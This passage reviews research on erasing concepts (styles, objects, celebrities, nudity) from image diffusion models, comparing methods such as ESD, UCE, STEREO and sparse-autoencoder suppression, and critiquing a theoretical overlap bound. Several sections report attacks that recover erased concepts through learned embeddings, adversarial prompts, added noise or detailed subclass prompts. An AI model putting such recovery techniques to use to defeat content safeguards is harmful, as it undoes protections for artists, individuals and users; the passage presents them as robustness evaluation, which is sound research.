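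To erase a concept, they choose features with the same score that Xiahou and colleagues later used, which compares activity on prompts with and without the concept. As the model draws, they look for places where a chosen feature's activation f exceeds its usual average, and replace f with

γ · m · f

where m is the feature's average activation on prompts with the concept and γ is a negative number. If f is 0.6, m is 0.5 and γ is −20, the new activation is −6. This goes well beyond switching the feature off, like the negative settings that Farrell and colleagues used in language models. The other features stay as they were, as does the part of the vector that the autoencoder can't reconstruct.

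This method erased 95.8 per cent of styles while keeping 99.1 per cent of other styles and 99.4 per cent of objects. For objects, the corresponding figures were 87.2, 85.6 and 74.1 per cent.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, thought that objects did worse because the autoencoder split each one across many features. They used the concept names in the prompts as labels and trained the autoencoder to assign each concept a single feature. The highest feature score for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Removing an object then took a weaker intervention, with the average multiplier γ going from about −21 to −7. Object erasure rose to 94.7 per cent, with 91.4 per cent of other objects and 88.5 per cent of styles kept. The results for styles hardly changed, as they had little room to improve.

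Both studies used the same generator, so its own representation of flowers can't have become more compact. The studies differed in the dictionary that the researchers used to describe and edit the generator, so some of the difficulty of erasing objects came from that dictionary. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead leaves each concept spread over many features but uses training to separate the patterns of different concepts.

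Cassano and colleagues' method still worked poorly on objects that blend into the style of a picture, such as flames and jellyfish. The benchmark classes these as objects, although they lack the firm outlines of a sandwich or a tower.

### Artist styles need slightly more layers

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, reached a different conclusion by measuring how much each layer contributes to erasure. They used SPEED, a closed-form method related to UCE that edits only the value matrices, to erase 73 artists' styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities. They then replaced one of the original model's 16 cross-attention layers at a time with its edited version, and measured that layer's contribution by the drop in the concept's score.

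They set negative contributions to zero and divided the rest by their total to obtain each layer's share p. The dispersion is

N = 1/(16 Σp²)

If all 16 layers contribute equally, N is 1. If four layers contribute a quarter each and the rest contribute nothing, Σp² is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so N is 0.25. Multiplying N by 16 therefore gives an effective number of layers.

| Concept | Dispersion N | Effective layers | Share of the top layer | Share of the top five |
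|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's style | 0.702 | 11.2 | 0.209 | 0.658 |
| Object | 0.635 | 10.2 | 0.262 | 0.700 |
| Celebrity | 0.229 | 3.7 | 0.724 | 0.893 |

Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that artists' styles are not compact, editable units as objects are. They also find that as they edited more layers, in order of importance, suppression grew more slowly for styles. But styles and objects differ by only about one layer out of 16, while objects and celebrities differ by more than six. On this measure, objects are almost as spread out as styles.

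The gap between celebrities and the other concepts is uncertain because the researchers scored celebrities differently. For styles and objects, they used CLIP to measure how well a picture matched the concept, and this score can fall gradually. For celebrities, they used a face recogniser, which may stop recognising a person as soon as one layer has changed the face enough. This would concentrate the measured contribution in that layer even if several layers had changed the face.

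The experiment also shows where SPEED's changes have an effect, which may not be where the generator stores the concept. Hase and colleagues found the same distinction in language models, and another erasure method might depend on different layers. A high dispersion does not mean that erasure failed, because the comparison included only concepts whose recognition fell below 3 per cent after the full edit.

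### How far the damage spreads

Zhang, Zhang and Liu also compared the side effects of erasing 50 styles and 50 objects. For each target, they chose 24 other concepts of the same kind, with eight near the target, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. Near styles belonged to the same family of styles as the target, and near objects belonged to the same semantic family. They measured how much erasing the target changed pictures of these concepts, combining changes in content and style. The table shows how the total change was distributed and where the eight worst-affected concepts came from.

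| Measure | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of damage to near concepts | 0.345 | 0.394 |
| Share of damage to far concepts | 0.325 | 0.294 |
| Near concepts among the eight worst affected | 0.370 | 0.465 |
| Far concepts among the eight worst affected | 0.323 | 0.248 |

If distance made no difference, every figure would be 0.333. The damage from erasing a style was therefore almost unrelated to distance, while the damage from erasing an object was moderately concentrated on concepts close to it. A second measure of style gave similar results. Erasure methods often protect a short list of concepts close to the target, and such a list would miss more of the damage when the target is a style than when it is an object.

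But these are shares of the damage, so they don't show that erasing a style does more damage in total. They also depend on how the researchers grouped styles into families. If the generator groups styles differently from art historians, the styles whose representations are most similar to the target's may be in the middle or far group.

To suppress styles without editing the weights, the researchers looked for directions shared by pictures with the same style but different content, and penalised those shared by pictures with the same content but different styles. On new pictures, the 15 selected directions scored 10.157 for response to shared style and 10.170 for response to shared content, while random directions scored 6.643 and 6.654. The selected directions responded more strongly to both but didn't separate them. This is more direct evidence than the layer counts that style and content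 are entangled, although the study has no matching result for objects.

Erasing a style can still leave the rest of the picture recognisable. In a test on seven artists, two versions of ESD left between 93 and 94 per cent of the requested things recognisable to CLIP. UnlearnCanvas used a different test and found a similar result, with ESD keeping 94 per cent of objects after style erasure.

### Styles in a shared dictionary

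Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. They chose ten features per block using a score like Cywiński and Deja's. Suppressing these features removed most of the 16 general concepts they tried.

Lei and Yao found styles "substantially harder to erase" than objects. They tried to erase cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e (a style of Japanese woodblock print), Van Gogh and watercolour. Raising the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 per block generally weakened the style but didn't fully remove it.

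Lei and Yao attribute much of this to the search for features. Their method ignores any feature that is active more than 90 per cent of the time in a block, because such features usually have little to do with the target. But a style like cyberpunk affects street signs, reflections, buildings and the light on all of them, so its features may be active over so much of the picture that the filter discards them. Suppression worked much better on the prompts used to find the features, where it largely removed the characteristic look of most of the five styles. Lei and Yao therefore think that styles can be erased and that the main difficulty is finding their features accurately.

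This evidence is weaker than the benchmark's because it consists of example pictures of five styles. One example combines an object with a colour, a quality that can apply to anything. When a green truck was erased, the truck disappeared but the green moved to the background.

### Closed-form erasure in a larger model

Novello and Tonello found that methods like UCE work less well in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, particularly for styles and nudity. The next table gives their results for erasing Van Gogh's style from SDXL. The scores are CLIP's ratings of how well the pictures match the artist's name, and the percentages are how often CLIP recognised the style.

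| Method | Van Gogh score | Van Gogh recognised (%) | Picasso score | Picasso recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.81 | 100 | 34.06 | 100 |
| UCE | 33.56 | 86 | 33.68 | 98 |
| SPEED | 33.49 | 92 | 33.67 | 100 |
| CA | 31.29 | 76 | 31.49 | 82 |
| SPACE | 30.00 | 72 | 27.85 | 58 |

SPACE, Novello and Tonello's own method, adds to UCE's objective a penalty on the absolute size of every weight. The penalty rules out UCE's one-step solution, so SPACE alternates between a small step that improves UCE's objective and one that moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. Weights that reach zero stay there unless the next step moves them far enough away. At the end, 80 to 90 per cent of the cross-attention weights are zero.

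One proposed explanation for UCE's weakness is the number of weights in the key and value matrices, which is 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. Many different edits would redirect "Van Gogh" to "art", and UCE uses the one with the smallest total change, which spreads tiny adjustments throughout the matrices. The penalty in SPACE leads to larger changes in fewer weights. Without the penalty, SPACE produced pictures similar to UCE's, so its repeated steps alone don't explain its success. Making UCE's edit stronger only degraded the pictures.

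These controls show that the penalty matters, but not that the number of weights caused the problem. UCE's objective can be solved separately for each row of a matrix, so in the earlier example, half of the old output remains whether the matrix has ten rows or ten thousand. A larger model may simply have more ways to pass on the style, for example through other words in the prompt.

The penalty may also weaken styles in general. When SPACE erased Van Gogh, his score fell by 3.8 points, but Picasso's fell by 6.2 and Andy Warhol's by 4.5. The scores of the five styles that should have stayed fell by 3.1 on average. Monet's fell by only 1.8, although his work is closer to Van Gogh's than Warhol's is. At least some of the experiments explicitly protected Monet, which may partly explain this. SPACE was more selective when it erased Van Gogh and Monet together, lowering their scores by about 4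 points each and those of the other four styles by 2.4 on average.

Although SPACE produces a sparse matrix, it changes most of the weights, because it sets most of a dense matrix to zero. Its success is therefore compatible with the idea that erasing a style requires changing many weights. This result doesn't show that styles are harder to erase than objects, because the comparison on SDXL included styles and nudity but no ordinary objects.

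### Filters and artists

The styles in UnlearnCanvas are much more uniform than those of real artists. A piece of software produced each style by processing photographs in the same way, whether they showed a dog or a waterfall, whereas an artist may paint the two quite differently. After a generator was fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a classifier identified the style of its images 98 per cent of the time. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried the same with WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, the classifier identified the style of 85.4 per cent of the original works but only 56.7 per cent of the generated ones.

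A uniform filter may need a simpler representation than an artist's whole manner, which would make it easier to remove. How the benchmark's generator learned its concepts may also matter. Stable Diffusion could draw dogs and trees before the fine-tuning, but it probably learned many of the filter styles only from the benchmark. The fine-tuning also used only 400 pictures of each style, compared with 1,200 of each object. A concept learned recently from a small, uniform set of pictures might be easier to erase than one learned from years of web images.

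This is the most plausible explanation for much of the disagreement, but it remains untested. A direct test would erase filter styles and artists' styles from the same generator with the same method, which none of these studies did.

### What the classifier counts as success

UnlearnCanvas counts an erasure as successful if the classifier chooses any label other than the target. A picture that still looks somewhat like a Van Gogh passes if it looks more like another of the available styles. LocoGen tries to erase a concept by withholding its name from a few layers, and people who rated its pictures saw partial changes like this more often for styles than for objects. A classifier that has to choose one label could count many of these pictures as complete erasures.

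The number of classes has a smaller effect. If the classifier labelled an erased model's pictures at random, the model would score about 98 per cent on 60 styles and 95 per cent on 20 objects. That difference accounts for at most three of the 12 points between the averages. A method that always produces the same fallback picture also loses more points on objects, because failing completely on the one class that matches the fallback lowers its average by five points with 20 classes but by less than two with 60.

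Having more styles than objects makes it harder to score well on style retention, because the classifier has more ways to be wrong. Styles and objects had similar retention scores, so the style scores may understate how well the models kept other styles. The scores also don't measure whether erasure lasts. In the same benchmark, erasing more styles sometimes brought back styles erased earlier.

### Broad and narrow interventions

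Part of the disagreement could be resolved if styles are harder to erase than objects only for methods that edit a few components. ESD and UCE change many layers, so they can erase a style that depends on 11 layers as easily as an object that depends on 10. A method that edits only the few most important layers would miss slightly more of the style than of the object.

But Cywiński and Deja changed a few features in a single block and still removed styles better than objects, so the breadth of the intervention can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoder's training data seems to matter more. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on prompts that named every style in the benchmark, while Lei and Yao used captions of everyday photographs, which rarely mention art movements.

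Cassano and colleagues trained autoencoders on half of the styles and tried to erase the other half. Cywiński and Deja's method erased only 50.7 per cent of these styles, compared with 95.8 per cent when the autoencoder had been trained on all the styles. Retention of other styles fell from 99.1 to 68.1 per cent. Cassano and colleagues' own method did only slightly better, erasing 53.1 per cent and keeping 69.9 per cent. These were still filter styles in the same generator, so neither the variety of real artists nor the size of the model can explain the drop. Sparse features therefore made styles easy to erase only when the autoencoder had been trained on those styles.

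Both styles and objects may be harder to erase from larger models. On SDXL-Turbo, Cassano and colleagues' method erased 63.6 per cent of objects and kept only 45.2 per cent of the others. However, they used classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and some of the apparent failure may come from that mismatch. Model size also can't explain the layer counts, because Zhang, Zhang and Liu used Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of the smaller models.

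### What the label still predicts

Whether a concept is a style or an object is a weak predictor of whether its erasure will succeed. In UnlearnCanvas, the averages for styles and objects differed by 12 points, while results ranged across methods from 57 to 99 per cent for styles and from 23 to 94 per cent for objects. With SalUn, the difference between styles and objects was reversed.

The labels "style" and "object" also each cover very different cases. Celebrities and churches are both bounded things, but the gap in measured dispersion between celebrities and objects was six times the gap between objects and styles. Among styles, Zarei and colleagues found that Van Gogh's took more blocks to remove than Picasso's. A filter applied evenly to photographs may have less in common with Van Gogh's style than the shared label implies.

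The label "style" or "object" is more useful for choosing a method and deciding what to check afterwards. For an artist's style, a search for a few highly specific features is likely to miss some relevant ones, and a list of similar artists is a poor way to predict what else the removal will damage. An object's features are easier to find, and the damage is somewhat more concentrated in related objects. The replacement also needs to be chosen more carefully for an object, because a method that only steers away from it may produce a picture with no clear subject.

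## Erasing an image concept that overlaps with its neighbours

How much a concept's representation overlaps with those of other concepts is a more direct measure than whether the concept is labelled a "style" or an "object". Wybitul and colleagues varied this overlap in language models by changing how they trained them. With an image generator that is already trained, researchers can instead compare concepts that overlap with their neighbours to different degrees. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, a team at the University of Illinois did this for ten kinds of object and also tried to prove that overlap makes some damage unavoidable.

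### Activation regions and the coefficient κ

The team ran prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser, at step 25 of 50. Averaging this output over the whole image gives one vector per prompt, which is a point in activation space. A concept's activation region is the set of points for all prompts whose pictures contain the concept. To give the region a volume, the definition adds everything within a distance ρ of any of these points. The overlap coefficient of a target concept is then

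κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of the target's region)

A κ of 0 means that the target shares nothing, and a κ of 1 means that other concepts cover its whole region.

Such volumes are impossible to compute directly in so many dimensions, so the researchers estimated κ from samples. They used the same 50 prompts for every concept, changing only the concept's name. For each target, they chose ten related candidates and three unrelated concepts, and kept the candidates whose average points were close to the target's as neighbours. They set ρ to the median distance between pairs of the target's points. The estimate of κ is the share of the target's points that lie within ρ of at least one neighbour's point.

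The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The number of neighbours doesn't explain the differences, since castle has six and dog has five. For horse, the points for "mare" alone cover 0.78 of the region, adding "pony" raises this to 0.81, and the other five neighbours add nothing.

The five targets stayed in roughly the same order, but their κ values varied with the step and layer. Castle's κ was 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40, and at step 25 it ranged from 0 to 0.39 across six layers.

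### The bound

The theorem relates two quantities. The first, ε, is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. The second, γ, is a limit on the average distance the edit moves the points of prompts about other concepts.

It rests on two stated assumptions. One is smoothness: when a point moves, the probability that the picture contains a given concept changes by at most L times the distance moved. The other is that any edit which achieves ε moves every point in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. The conclusion is

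γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

The more thoroughly a method erases a concept, and the more of the concept's region other concepts share, the further the method has to move the activations of those other concepts.

To estimate L, the researchers varied the prompts and took the largest ratio of the change in probability to the distance moved, which was 0.174. If a method leaves at most a 5 per cent chance of drawing the target, (1 − ε)/L is 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. The average movement must therefore be at least 0.89 × 5.5 ≈ 4.9 for dog and 0.27 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for castle.

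The formula can also be rearranged to give a lower bound on ε, ε ≥ 1 − Lγ/κ. If an edit may move other concepts by only 2 on average, then ε is at least 0.61 for dog, so some prompt must still produce a dog at least 61 per cent of the time. For castle the bound is negative, so it does not rule out complete erasure.

### Two gaps in the proof

The proof starts with a prompt for which the original model always produces the target. After the edit, the probability of producing the target is at most ε, so by the smoothness assumption the prompt's point has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. This step is sound for such prompts, and it makes the second assumption almost redundant.

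The proof next concludes that, because the overlap makes up a share κ of the target's region, at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have points in the overlap. The researchers state this as an extra assumption, called mass-volume regularity, and say that it holds when prompts spread roughly evenly over their regions. This step is the weak one, because the first share is measured against the target's region and the second against all prompts about other concepts. Suppose that the dog region has a volume of 10, that other concepts cover 9 of it, and that the regions of all other concepts together have a volume of 1,000. Then κ is 0.9, but evenly spread prompts would land in the overlap only 0.9 per cent of the time, so the bound would be 100 times too high.

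The correct multiplier is the share of other concepts' prompts that fall inside the target's region, which κ doesn't measure. The team's own set-up shows how large the error can be. It lists 65 concepts, and the theorem averages over all of them except the target. Dog has five neighbours among the other 64, and the researchers found negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt about those five fell in the overlap, they would make up 8 per cent of the other concepts' prompts, far below 89 per cent.

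A second gap is that the proof applies the minimum movement to the whole enlarged region, including points that are only within ρ of a real target point. Suppose a donkey prompt lies within ρ of a horse prompt, and a detector never mistakes the donkey for a horse. The detector's probability of a horse then falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of at most ρ, so L must be at least 1/ρ. With L that large, the minimum movement that smoothness requires is at most ρ for the horse's point and zero for the donkey's.

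The theorem therefore limits what can happen to prompts whose pictures already count as the target at least sometimes. The claim that erasing horses must harm pictures of donkeys depends on the experiments, because the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Thirteen methods compared

The researchers applied thirteen erasure methods to each of the five targets, except that they did not apply SAeUron to castle, for which it had no features. They generated pictures from four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts named the target. Indirect prompts omitted the name but used words that often appear with it in web captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for horse. Neighbour prompts named related concepts, and control prompts named unrelated ones such as cactus and melon. A CLIP classifier assigned each picture one of the 65 labels.

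The next table gives averages for eleven of the methods. "Neighbours kept" is the classifier's accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of its accuracy with the original model.

| Method | Approach | Target absent, direct prompts (%) | Target drawn, indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | Rewrites keys and values | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Alters the text embedding | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
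| ESD | Steers away from the prompt | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| EDiff | Retrains with a constraint to protect other output | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Trains against prompts that recover the target | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Filters the prompt's embedding | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | Suppresses sparse features | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Steers away while the model runs | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
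| SalUn | Trains selected weights towards a substitute | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Edits out embeddings that recover the target | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Erases the target with several embeddings that recover it | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

The other two methods, TRUST and CPE, are designed to protect other concepts. TRUST removed the target from 94.2 per cent of direct pictures and kept 76.4 per cent of neighbours, while CPE removed it from 99.6 per cent and kept 71.9 per cent. No method averaged both above 90 per cent on direct erasure and above 80 per cent on neighbours.

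Erasing a concept mostly damaged its neighbours. Twelve of the methods kept more than 85 per cent of the unrelated concepts on average. The exception was STEREO, which kept 70.8 per cent overall and only 27 per cent after erasing "horse".

Some methods in the table fall short of what is possible. SLD and STEREO were almost equal on direct prompts, but SLD leaked less on indirect prompts and kept three times as many neighbours. SAeUron leaked the most and still lost many neighbours, largely because of one target. After it erased dog, 18.5 per cent of indirect prompts still produced a dog, but only 4.3 per cent of the neighbours survived.

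Leakage should also be compared with how often the original model drew the concept from the same indirect prompts. It drew a cat for 96.0 per cent of the cat prompts, but a castle for only 9.5 per cent of the castle prompts, so ESD's 6.5 per cent leakage for castle is about two thirds of the original rate. After erasure with SEOT, the indirect dog prompts produced a dog 30 per cent of the time, slightly more often than before.

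### Does a larger κ mean more damage?

STEREO gives the cleanest comparison between targets because it removed each of them from at least 93 per cent of direct pictures. The table compares it with ESD. "Movement" is the average distance that neighbours' activations moved at a later layer. These distances are much larger than those in the worked example because they were calculated without averaging over the image.

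| Target | κ | STEREO: neighbours kept (%) | STEREO: movement | ESD: neighbours kept (%) | ESD: movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 75.9 | 83.0 | 128.4 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 234.2 | 87.4 | 194.8 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 233.4 | 81.1 | 213.6 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 240.9 | 58.0 | 221.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 257.0 | 93.5 | 235.4 |

As κ rises, STEREO keeps a smaller share of neighbours at every step. ESD moves the neighbours further at every step, but the damage doesn't always increase. ESD moved dog's neighbours further than any other target's, yet kept more of them. It also moved castle's neighbours much further than STEREO did but harmed them far less. The bound limits movement, so even a correct version would not predict how many neighbours a model can still draw.

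The researchers also used these movements to test the formula. They estimated L for each target by dividing κ(1 − ε) by STEREO's movement, and the five estimates fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035. They took this agreement as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But the estimates come from the same data they are meant to explain, and they combine κ from the middle layer with movement from a later one. At the later layer, κ was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With the κ values from that layer, the estimates of L range from 0.0015 to 0.0050 and no longer agree.

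Four of the five targets are animals with a κ close to 0.8, so the main trend depends heavily on castle. To fill the gap, the team added snake (0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83), and erased them with EDiff, ESD, SalUn and STEREO. Averaged over these methods, the share of neighbours kept fell from 65.0 per cent for snake to 58.8 per cent for car. The order is as predicted, but the change is small and the erasures were not equally strong, with ESD removing 97.9 per cent of snakes but only 39.7 per cent of trees.

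Considering all ten targets together strengthens the evidence that κ predicts damage to neighbouring concepts for STEREO and weakens it for ESD. The rank correlation between κ and the share of neighbours kept is −0.81 for STEREO and −0.15 for ESD. So κ seems to predict damage well only when a method erases aggressively.

In the results for individual targets, only three combinations of method and target reached both 90 per cent erasure and 80 per cent preservation: SEOT on castle, AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. Castle and snake had the lowest κ of the targets. This is the best support for the researchers' suggestion that people could measure κ before choosing a concept to erase.

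### SDXL and FLUX

In tests on SDXL, ESD kept 90.9 per cent of neighbours when erasing cat (κ = 0.65), 85.0 per cent when erasing castle (κ = 0.72) and 77.1 per cent when erasing dog (κ = 0.92). Dog was also the least thoroughly erased, so stronger erasure can't explain the greater damage to its neighbours. Castle's κ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a concept's overlap with its neighbours can differ greatly between generators, and anyone using κ to warn of damage would have to measure it again for each model.

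FLUX mixes text and image in joint attention and has no equivalent cross-attention layer. A substitute measure gave values near 1 for every target, but also for airplane and teapot, so it could not distinguish overlapping concepts from unrelated ones. ESD severely damaged neighbouring concepts in FLUX, keeping 35.6 per cent of them for dog, 37.8 per cent for cat and 40.5 per cent for castle, while at least 95 per cent of the unrelated concepts survived. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD had erased dog about as thoroughly but kept 93.5 per cent of its neighbours.

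This damage probably doesn't come from FLUX's text encoder, T5, which showed no overlap between any of the five targets and their neighbours on the same estimator. But in SDXL's CLIP embeddings, nine out of ten concepts overlapped completely.

### Why a deeper erasure does more harm

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) erases a concept in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for a text embedding that brings it back. The second returns to the original model and trains it once, steering it away from all the embeddings found and towards a harmless "anchor" concept. The paper reports that this largely preserved the model's other abilities.

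In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) found that erasing one embedding of a concept also removed others with a cosine of at least 0.6 to it. A new search still found embeddings that restored the concept, with cosines of only 0.3 to 0.4. They concluded that a concept occupies several directions, all of which an eraser has to cover. Later attacks succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time when STEREO's second stage erased two of the embeddings found by searching, but only 3.2 per cent of the time when it erased three. The Illinois team used two, so its version of STEREO may have been less resistant to such attacks than the method can be.

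When concepts overlap, an edit this thorough can damage the neighbours of the concept it removes. Suppose that a generator represents a horse with 3 units of a feature shared by all equine animals and 1 unit of a feature specific to horses. It represents a donkey with the same 3 shared units and 1 unit of a donkey-specific feature. The prompt "jockey at the racetrack" activates only the shared feature, and the rest of the scene leads the model to draw a horse. A shallow edit changes the response to the word "horse", which leaves donkeys intact, but the model still draws a horse for the jockey prompt. A deep edit removes the shared feature, which stops the model from drawing that horse but also removes most of the donkey's representation. The representations of the two animals have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so the earlier results on linear erasure apply to them.

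The conflict is unavoidable only if the indirect prompt depends solely on the shared feature. If "jockey" also activates the feature specific to horses, an edit could remove that feature without erasing the donkey. Two concepts that overlap under κ can still differ in a direction that a precise method could use.

Some evidence suggests that present methods do more damage than they need to. Nguyen and colleagues blame STEREO's losses partly on pushing the model away from the target. Their own method maps the target onto a nearby general concept, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. For Van Gogh's style, attacks with newly found embeddings succeeded 5 per cent of the time against their method and 0 per cent against STEREO. The FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) was 17.2 for their method, 28.0 for STEREO and 17.0 for the original model. In *AEGIS*, Li et al. also report fewer successful attacks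 with no loss of general image quality. But preserving general quality is easier than preserving neighbouring concepts, since most captions mention nothing close to the erased concept.

Limiting an edit to part of the picture doesn't solve the problem either, because concepts can overlap in the representation without overlapping in the image. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that erasing a fine-grained concept only where it appears can still weaken similar ones.

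### People and artists' styles

The Illinois team tested only objects, but indirect leakage also affects styles. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that after SPM, the method with small blocking adapters, erased Van Gogh's style from a model, the model still produced that style when asked for a painting of a starry night.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, tested whether damage to neighbours occurs for people and styles too. They erased four celebrities and four artists one at a time, then compared each edited model's pictures of 50 other celebrities or 50 other styles with the original model's. Existing methods preserved general scenes better than they preserved close peers, such as Will Smith when Barack Obama was erased. The study didn't estimate κ, so it can't show whether the most entangled people or styles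 were damaged most.

Their method limits how far an edit goes. It rotates the target's keys and values until their cosine similarity to the originals falls below a chosen threshold. It also penalises the edit if the keys and values lose more than 60 per cent of their original similarity to a general concept such as "person". On people and styles, it balanced erasure and preservation better than the methods they compared it with.

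They measured robustness to attack only for nudity. The preservation score in the next table compares pictures generated from ordinary captions with those from the original model, and a lower score is better.

| Method | Attacks with new embeddings that succeed (%) | Change in ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 79 | 4.05 |
| ESD | 69 | 13.94 |
| Chatthee and colleagues' method | 20 | 1.43 |
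| STEREO | 4 | 139.47 |
| DUO | 1 | 6.44 |

DUO, which trains the model to prefer clothed versions of pictures, resisted this attack slightly better than STEREO and changed ordinary pictures far less. A different attack, which searches for ordinary words, succeeded 47 per cent of the time against DUO and 8 per cent against STEREO. Some of STEREO's damage therefore seems to be a side effect of protection that DUO lacks, but the table doesn't suggest a fixed trade-off between durability and damage.

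### When the neighbour is a kind of the target

The Illinois results also depend on which concepts are supposed to survive the erasure. All five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are themselves dogs. The classifier has separate labels for them, so a picture of a labrador counts as a preserved neighbour rather than a failure to erase dogs.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, arguing that erasing "vehicle" should also erase cars and red cars. They grouped 79 everyday objects into 11 superclasses, such as vehicle and food, and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts.

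Erasing a superclass such as "vehicle" with the six methods mostly didn't stop prompts for its subclasses from producing it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompts for kinds of vehicle produced a recognisable vehicle 95.7 per cent of the time before "vehicle" was erased, and between 91.6 and 95.4 per cent afterwards. For seven of the 11 superclasses, at least 81 per cent of the pictures from subclass prompts still showed the superclass with every method. The methods worked best on kitchen items and indoor objects, where the figure was between 57 and 66 per cent.

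The models could also still draw an erased concept when the prompt added details. For example, they drew a red bird after "bird" was erased. Erasing the 63 detailed versions of a concept one after another suppressed it more effectively than erasing them all at once. This is further evidence that one edit to one phrase affects only part of a concept.

Erasure also damaged neighbouring concepts outside the erased group, especially the closest ones. Erasing "blue couch" also removed the models' ability to generate blue chairs. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise reports that damage is concentrated on related concepts, and adds that erasing A can harm B more than erasing B harms A. The cosine similarity between two concepts is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

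Saha and colleagues found another side effect that κ doesn't measure. They prompted models for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, such as the couch in "a blue couch and a potted plant". The original model put the attribute on the wrong object 35 per cent of the time. After erasure, this rose to between 52 and 61 per cent, depending on the method. In one example, attention for the word "wooden" shifted from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. This can happen even if the two objects have dissimilar representations, because the adjective remains in the prompt and the model applies it to the other object.

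The disagreement over subclasses changes how to read the figures for dog. ESD's 93.5 per cent is excellent preservation by the Illinois standard but an almost complete failure by the standard of Saha and colleagues. For someone who wants no dogs, STEREO's 1.8 per cent may be close to the desired result. Castle's neighbours, which include palaces and cathedrals, are mostly not castles, so losing them is real damage. The choice of neighbours therefore explains part of the contrast between dog and castle. It can't account for everything, because horse's neighbours include donkeys and zebras, and STEREO visibly damaged both.

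## What returns after erasure

If an image generator draws an empty street for the prompt "a cat on a street", it may have lost the ability to draw cats, or the word "cat" may no longer trigger that ability. The picture alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws something coherent even for a meaningless string of letters, so we would expect a coherent picture without a cat in either case. Several groups have therefore looked for erased concepts with other methods.

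### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for concept erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides the picture, so the concept's name guides the model towards something else. In destruction-based removal, the name still guides the model towards the concept, but the edit makes the model less likely to draw it under any prompt, including an empty one.

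Suppose a generator draws a golf ball in 1 per cent of its pictures when the prompt is empty, and the prompt "golf ball" multiplies the odds by 10,000, to about 100 to 1. Avoidance might cut that multiplier to 1, so that the prompt produces a golf ball only 1 per cent of the time. Anything else that favours golf balls, such as a half-finished picture of one, still raises the odds as much as before. Removal leaves the multiplier at 10,000 but lowers the starting probability, say to one in a billion. The prompt then raises the odds only to about 1 in 100,000, and a half-finished picture also has to raise them from one in a billion.

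Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. Earlier sections cover UCE, RECE, STEREO and gradient ascent. Of the two versions of ESD, ESD-x trains only the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoiser. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction from the copy's.

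The next table uses figures from the study's preprint to show the percentage of times a classifier recognised the erased concept under five conditions. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that nobody had tried to erase.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Added noise | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
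| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
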